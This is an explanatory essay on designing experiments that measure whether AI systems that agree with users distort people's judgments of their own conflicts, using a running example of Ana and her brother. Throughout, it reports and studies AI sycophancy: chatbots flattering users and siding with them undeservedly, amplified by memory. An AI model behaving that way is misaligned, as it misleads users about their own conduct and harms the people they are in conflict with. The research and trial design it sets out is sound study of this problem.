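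Memory can make an AI more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invited undeserved agreement, and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly, so length alone doesn't seem to be the cause. The study tested single replies to invented users. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes a similar effect of stored details in long conversations. An AI that remembers Ana's complaints about her brother could be more likely to take her side after their next argument.

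The trial also couldn't test the spirals that appear in mathematical models, because those depend on a user returning to the same belief repeatedly. Participants picked from a list of topics and started afresh each time, so few can have spent three weeks building a case about one grievance. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, but a trial of this size provides little evidence about rare cases like that of Eugene Torres.

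Real users also choose when to open the chat. Ana might do so mainly after a quarrel, when she most wants to hear that she was right and would rather not call a friend who might disagree. A study that schedules four conversations a week can't show how that habit would affect her over a year.

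## Which experiments could measure the harm reliably

Feeling more in the right is not always harmful. If Ana thinks better of her conduct after talking to the AI, that is bad if she treated her brother badly, but good if she had been blaming herself for nothing. Researchers have no answer key to tell them which is true, so they need to measure more than how right people feel they were.

Researchers can detect some signs of harm without knowing the correct judgment of a person's conduct. Ana might start judging herself more leniently than she judges other people, or move further from the view of outsiders who have heard both sides. She might never give her brother an apology she owes him. She might also become more confident in a false belief about that evening. Each of these signs needs its own measure, and any of those measures can mislead.

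### Judging the same act from either side

In a role-reversal test, people judge the same act from both sides. Ana would rate her own lie, then a version in which her brother skips her birthday and tells her he is ill:

leniency toward oneself = rating of own act − rating of the same act by the other person

If she rates her own lie 5 out of 7 and his 3, her score is the difference, 2. Nobody has to know how bad the lie really was, because the test only compares her two ratings.

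People's usual scores depend on who the other person is, even though zero looks like the natural score for a fair person. In *I and My Friends are Good People*, Hess, Cossette and Hareli (2016) asked 212 people to imagine a rude act between strangers, such as cutting off another driver. Those who imagined doing it rated it as less rude than those who imagined being its target (*d* = 0.39). Another 245 people imagined a rude act between friends, and their ratings showed no clear gap between the two roles. In one of these stories, which resembled Ana's, someone backed out of a dinner at the last minute to accept another invitation. Weiss and Burgmer (2021), in *Other-serving double standards*, found the reverse in three studies with 1,019 people, who judged imagined misdeeds more leniently when a close friend or partner committed them than when they committed them themselves.

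The evidence is also mixed on whether people judge themselves more leniently than strangers. Northeastern University describes an experiment in which about 88% of participants gave themselves the easier of two tasks without using the fair method on offer. They judged this more mildly than other participants judged a stranger who did the same. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* describes a 2024 repeat with 610 people, in which participants generally thought that members of another group had acted as fairly as they themselves had.

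Researchers should compare the scores of people who consulted an agreeable AI with the scores of people who used no AI, rather than with zero. If the first group averages +0.5 and the second averages −0.5, the AI has raised the average by one point, even though both averages are equally far from zero.

The test misses some harms. If the AI persuades Ana that a lie like hers is harmless no matter who tells it, both ratings rise and her score stays the same. She might also notice that the second case is her own in reverse and give matching answers to look fair. Asking about the reversed case a few weeks later, with different details, would make that harder.

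Another option is to give people a reason to switch standards, because dropping a principle once it puts them at a disadvantage is stronger evidence of a double standard than a difference between two ratings. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, participants chose a principle for distributing help, and the researchers later changed who stood to gain from it. In three of four studies, participants who now stood to lose kept their principle more often if they had first chosen it without knowing their own position than if they had known it.

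### Outsiders and the other party

Reddit voters mostly read one person's story. Researchers could instead give a panel both people's accounts and measure how far each participant's self-rating is from the panel's average. They should use the absolute difference, because random assignment makes the panel's ratings about the same on average in every group. Subtracting those ratings and keeping the sign would therefore reproduce the difference between groups in how right participants think they are.

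Suppose the panel rates two people at 4 out of 7. One rates himself at 2, and the other rates herself at 6. If an agreeable AI adds a point to each self-rating, he moves closer to the panel and she moves further away. Their average distance stays at 2, which hides both changes. Researchers should also report the results separately for people who started above the panel's rating and people who started below it.

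Judges disagree too. If their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of nine judges will typically be about 0.5 points (1.5 / √9) from the average of a very large panel. A larger panel reduces that noise but not the errors that judges share. According to *Perceptual discrepancies in the experience and reporting of violence against children*, people who hear about psychological violence typically rate it as less severe than those who lived through it. A panel could similarly underestimate how much another snub hurts someone who has been snubbed for years.

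Ana's brother knows about those years, but he isn't neutral. *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990) compared people's stories about being angered with their stories about angering someone else. People who had caused the anger tended to present their behavior as understandable and the matter as closed, while those who had been angered tended to describe the behavior as arbitrary and the harm as lasting. So Ana and her brother would probably disagree even if she had never opened the chat. His reports are more useful for what happened afterward, such as whether she rang and whether he thought she meant what she said.

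### Apologies and amends

People can say that they should apologize and then not do it. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, a change of 0.66 standard deviations in intention led to a change of 0.36 in behavior. At that rate, the difference of about 0.3 that Cheng and colleagues found in people's intention to repair real conflicts would become a difference of about 0.16 in actual amends. This estimate is rough because the experiments covered other kinds of behavior.

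People may also overestimate how readily they apologize. In Hess and colleagues' study of strangers, people who imagined being rude rated their likelihood of apologizing at 6.2 on an 11-point scale, while those on the receiving end rated the stranger's likelihood of apologizing at 3.4.

Researchers could instead record whether people apologize and what they give up to do it. An experiment in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* varied the cost of an apology by charging a fee to send it. People who received a costly apology did not send a complaint to the person who had treated them unfairly. A trial could give Ana £10 and record how much of it she spends on a present for her brother.

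More apologies aren't always better. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, studied 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late, and found that some apologies did more harm than sending nothing. A company's message to a customer is very different from a call to a brother, but families also have people who apologize for everything. Researchers therefore need the panel's opinion on whether each person owed an apology. The table shows why, with invented numbers for 100 conflicts per group. In each group, the panel thinks that 60 people owed an apology:

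| Group | Owed and made | Owed but not made | Made but not owed | Total apologies | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 36 | 24 | 8 | 44 | 32 |
| Agreeable AI | 24 | 36 | 4 | 28 | 40 |
| Disapproving AI | 48 | 12 | 28 | 76 | 40 |

Counting apologies would make the disapproving AI look much better than the others. Counting mistakes makes it as bad as the agreeable one.

### Responsibility, facts and confidence

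Asking about responsibility separately can reveal changes that a rating of rightness misses. In Hess and colleagues' study of friends, people who imagined being rude and those on the receiving end rated the act about equally rude. But those who imagined being rude saw it as more a result of the situation and less under their own control.

Researchers should ask Ana separately how responsible she was for the lie and for not ringing her brother, because she lied before she consulted the AI. She should rate her responsibility from 0 to 100 instead of dividing it between herself and the AI, so that people who talked to no AI can answer too. Her answer could still mislead, because by "I wasn't really responsible" she may mean "I did nothing wrong".

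Many quarrels also involve facts that someone can check. *ASIDE* (2026), a study of couples revisiting an old argument, recruited only people who still had the chat log. Researchers could ask Ana how sure she is that she canceled before six o'clock, then look at her messages.

One person supplies only a few such claims, but 500 people with four claims each supply 2,000, which is enough to measure a group's calibration. Suppose that 70% of claims are correct in every group, and people are on average 75% sure of them after a neutral AI and 85% sure after an agreeable one. People are then overconfident by 5 percentage points after the neutral AI and by 15 after the agreeable one. The AI had no access to the log, so its agreement gave people no good reason to be surer. This measure can't assess quarrels about things no log records, such as what someone meant.

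Confidence does harm when it rises further than accuracy justifies and affects what people do. Ana might be so sure of her version that she never asks her brother for his. But someone who is right about 80% of her claims and only 60% sure of them would be better calibrated if an AI made her 75% sure. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people became more certain after talking to the default AI, but they also made smaller errors on tasks with a right answer.

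### Which comparison answers which question

The choice of comparison group can greatly change a result. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* combined trials of group therapy. Patients in group therapy did 0.89 standard deviations better than people who were on a waiting list or received minimal attention. They did 0.28 better than people in usual care and 0.12 worse than people in other active treatments, but both of these differences could be due to chance.

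Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable AI with a disapproving one. That difference has two parts:

(agreeable − disapproving) = (agreeable − neutral) + (neutral − disapproving)

The neutral average cancels out on the right-hand side, so the total can't show how large each part is. For real conflicts, perceived rightness averaged about 5.2 with the agreeable AI and 4.2 with the disapproving one. The neutral averages in this table are invented, and all of them fit that result:

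| Neutral average (invented) | Agreeable − neutral | Neutral − disapproving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 4.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

In the last row, agreement backfires, as it might if people distrust open flattery.

A group with no AI allows a further split:

(agreeable − no AI) = (agreeable − neutral) + (neutral − no AI)

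The last term is the effect of talking a conflict through with an AI that takes no side. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that perceived rightness averages 4.9 without AI, 4.6 after a neutral AI and 4.9 after an agreeable one. Agreement then raises perceived rightness by 0.3 compared with the neutral AI, but the agreeable AI makes no difference compared with no AI. Two teams could correctly report opposite conclusions, depending on which comparison they made.

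The right comparison depends on the question:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Do the AI products people use leave them worse off? | Default AI against no AI |
| Does agreement itself change people's judgment? | Agreeable AI against neutral AI |
| Do people lose something by asking an AI instead of a friend? | Default AI against the friend they would have asked |

To measure the effects of consumer products, an experiment needs a default AI that behaves like those products. Naveed and Fain gave their default AI no instructions, while Conlon and Schwardmann wrote instructions that imitated consumer products. Apps are often more sycophantic than the developer interface, so researchers should compare their default AI with the app. In a study that lasts weeks, participants without AI will also talk to friends and family. They therefore fairly represent life without AI, as long as the researchers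 record whom they asked.

A neutral AI used as a control can have effects of its own. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* warns that control treatments designed to seem credible may accidentally contain active ingredients. Presenting several points of view could be one such ingredient in a neutral AI. Adding a group that chats about something unrelated would help detect its effect.

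Few experiments compare AI with the people someone would otherwise ask. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* had separate groups for human influence, AI influence and no influence across 18 moral dilemmas, and Maier and colleagues compared ChatGPT with another participant. To measure the effect of consulting an AI instead of a friend, researchers could have participants name a friend, then randomly assign them to talk to that friend or to an AI. Differences between the friend's advice and the AI's would be part of that effect. To test whether people react differently to the label "AI", researchers would need to give participants identical advice and change only the label.

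### Keeping the comparison fair

Researchers should record people's judgments before the chat as well as after it. The first rating shows who already doubted themselves, and adjusting for it makes the results more precise. If the first and final ratings have a correlation of *r*, the study needs only 1 − *r*² times as many people for the same precision, or 64% as many when *r* is 0.6.

The wording of the first and later questions has to match, though. In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues first asked people about seeking advice from "an AI chatbot" in general, then asked each week about the particular chatbot they were using. They left the first answers out of their main analysis because the questions measured different things.

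Asking first can also affect the results. People may defend an answer once they have given it, and asking people what they intend to do can affect whether they do it, as studies of blood donation have found. Researchers can measure this effect by skipping the first questions for a random part of each group.

Participants whose chatbot gushes over them may also guess that the study is about flattery and give the answers they think the researchers want. Researchers can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about and check whether those who guessed correctly answered differently. They shouldn't simply exclude the people who guessed correctly, because an agreeable AI may be easier to spot than a neutral one, and the remaining groups would then no longer be comparable. Reports from the other party are less vulnerable to this problem if that person doesn't know which AI the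 participant used.

Instructions don't guarantee that an AI behaves as intended, so researchers need to check its behavior. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their chatbots before the study, had a language model grade a sample of the actual conversations, and asked participants how validating or challenging the AI had been. Researchers also need to decide whether an "agreeable" AI should support people's opinions or take their side. It can't do both for someone who feels guilty, like Ana, because supporting her opinion means agreeing that she did wrong. A trial that mixed the two could find no average effect even if each had a strong one, because they could cancel out.

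Experiments that use imagined conflicts have a further problem, because the AI's agreement may have a larger effect in some stories than in others. Suppose the true effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.3. However many people take part, the average effect over *k* stories has a standard error of at least 0.3 / √*k*. That is 0.15 for four stories, the number Cheng and colleagues used, and about 0.05 for 30.

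In their study of real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that accounting for the type of conflict barely changed the effect on perceived rightness (from 1.03 to 1.05). An uneven mix of types therefore doesn't explain the result, but the effect could differ for types the study didn't include. It's better to let participants bring any conflict they have, so that the study samples conflicts as well as people.

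People drop out of longer studies. In the three-week trial, 15.7% of people in the AI groups didn't complete all the sessions, and 10% of the group without AI didn't complete both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout, but their test appears to compare only three groups, presumably the three with AI. Losses can be much larger over longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and only 37.1% of them answered again about a year later.

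Missing answers could change a study's conclusion. In an invented example, one group uses an agreeable AI, the other uses no AI, and each starts with 100 people. In the agreeable group, 85 report back and 34 of them have apologized (40%). In the group without AI, 90 report back and 45 have apologized (50%). If all the missing people in the agreeable group apologized and none in the other group did, the true rates are 49% and 45%, which reverses the result. In the opposite case, they are 34% and 55%. Researchers should keep everyone in their assigned group, report the results under both extreme assumptions, and ask the other party about people who stop answering.

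Preregistration keeps researchers from choosing the most striking of many outcomes after they have seen the data. It is most useful if they also state what would count as no effect. In their experiment on warning labels, Ibrahim and colleagues would conclude that a label didn't work only if the whole plausible range for its benefit lay below *d* = 0.15. Two of their six comparisons for perceived rightness and repair intention clearly met this standard. The other four were also not significant, but they did not clearly rule out a benefit of that size.

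### How many people a trial needs

To compare two equal groups, researchers need about this many people in each:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* < 0.05), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing that threshold if the true effect is *d*. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people:

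| True effect (*d*) | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 252 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 1,572 |
| 0.15 | 698 | 2,792 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 6,280 |

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group for the experiment on labels, which matches the third row. The same formula gives the number needed to rule out a harm of size *d*. If the true effect is zero, the plausible range from groups of that size has an 80% chance of staying below *d* on the harmful side.

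Detecting part of an effect requires more people than detecting the whole effect. The gap in perceived rightness between agreeable and disapproving AI in real conflicts was about 0.6, which a study with 44 people per group could detect. If agreement caused half of that gap, a study would need 175 per group to detect that half. Detecting the difference in actual amends, estimated earlier at about 0.16, would require more than 600 per group.

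### A trial with both people in the conflict

A trial that combined the best of these measures could work like this:

1. **Recruit pairs.** Siblings, friends, couples or housemates who have an unresolved conflict sign up together, and each consents separately.
2. **Collect both accounts.** Each person privately describes what happened. They rate how far each of them was in the right, how sure they are of this and how responsible they feel. They also say how sure they are of a few facts that messages or receipts can confirm.
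3. **Choose one person by lot.** Otherwise the person who feels guiltier, or angrier, might volunteer for the chat.
4. **Assign that person at random** to no chat, a neutral AI, a default AI or an agreeable AI that takes the user's side.
5. **Repeat the ratings** right after the chat, or after the same amount of time without one. The chosen person also receives £10 and can spend any of it on the other.
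6. **Ask a panel.** Nine judges read both accounts without knowing which group the pair was in. They rate how far each person was in the right and decide whether either owed an apology. They see only what people wrote before the chat, so the AI can't influence their verdict.
7. **Follow up after one week and six weeks.** Both people separately report whether anyone apologized, whether the apology seemed sincere and how they are getting on.

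Two follow-ups are better than one because effects can fade and quarrels often resolve on their own. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had used a chatbot were less distressed after seven days than a comparison group. After a month the advantage was smaller, and both groups felt considerably better than at the start.

The trial's first main test would compare the agreeable and neutral groups to see whether agreement moves people's self-ratings away from the panel's. The second would compare the default group with the group without a chat to see whether an ordinary AI leads to more mistakes about apologies, both missing and needless, by the sixth week. With two main tests, researchers should use a stricter threshold for each (*p* < 0.025), which raises the 15.7 in the formula to about 19.0. To detect an effect of 0.2, such as a rise in mistakes from 32% to 42%,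 they would need 475 pairs per group. If a fifth of pairs drop out, they would have to recruit 594 per group, or almost 2,400 pairs in total. That is about three and a half times as many people as took part in the three-week trial.

Even this trial would have serious weaknesses. Pairs who sign up together are still on speaking terms, so the trial would miss the worst conflicts. Describing a quarrel to researchers may prompt people in every group to make up, which would shrink the differences between groups. Some people assigned to no chat would consult ChatGPT at home. One conversation also can't show what happens to someone who consults an AI after every quarrel. A fifth group, assigned to talk to a friend, could test the effect of consulting an AI instead of a friend, but would require another 594 pairs.

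Being told to use an AI may also affect people differently from choosing to use one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) raises this concern in its title and reports a 28-day trial that assigned people to daily conversations with ChatGPT. Researchers could let a randomly selected part of the sample choose whether to chat, then compare them with people who had no choice.

### Ethical limits

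The trial would deliberately give some people one-sided advice about their partner, who could suffer as a result. Both partners should therefore know about this risk before they agree to take part, even if only one of them talks to an AI. In *ASIDE*, either partner could end the session for both, and the same rule would make sense here.

Warning participants that the AI might side with them even when they are wrong could weaken the effect researchers want to measure. The experiment on warning labels suggests that the effect wouldn't weaken much, so researchers have little excuse for withholding the warning. Everyone in the chat groups should get the same warning. At the end, researchers should explain, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, that they had assigned the AI's stance and that it was not a real judgment of the person's behavior.

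The trial should exclude relationships that involve violence, threats or control, where pressure to apologize could be dangerous. Outsiders tend to underrate psychological abuse, so researchers should ask each person about it privately instead of relying on the written accounts. They should also watch for distress during the trial. *SpeakSoftly* (2026), which tested an AI that helps couples argue more gently, made its real-life phase voluntary and had participants report immediately after using the AI in a real conflict.

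This trial should not include a disapproving AI, because such an AI would condemn some people who had done nothing wrong, and none of the three questions about comparisons requires it.

### Results that would count against harm

Several results would be evidence that agreeable advice does little harm, at least in conflicts like these:

- **Ordinary AI doesn't lead to more mistakes about apologies.** The plausible range for the default AI, compared with no chat, would have to exclude an increase of 0.2 or more. The other party should also be about as satisfied in both groups.
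- **People feel more in the right but move closer to the panel.** The AI would then mostly be correcting excessive self-blame.
- **Confidence rises no faster than accuracy.** People would be surer of the checkable facts, but also right about them more often.
- **The change fades without consequences.** People would think better of themselves after the chat, but by the sixth week the groups would have the same self-ratings and the same record of apologies.

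If participants did worse with the agreeable AI than with the neutral one, but no worse with the default AI than with no chat, agreement would be capable of harm that current products don't cause overall. Companies would then have a reason not to make their products more agreeable. A statistically insignificant result wouldn't by itself be evidence against harm. For example, a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.30 includes zero, but also a harm larger than the trial was designed to detect.
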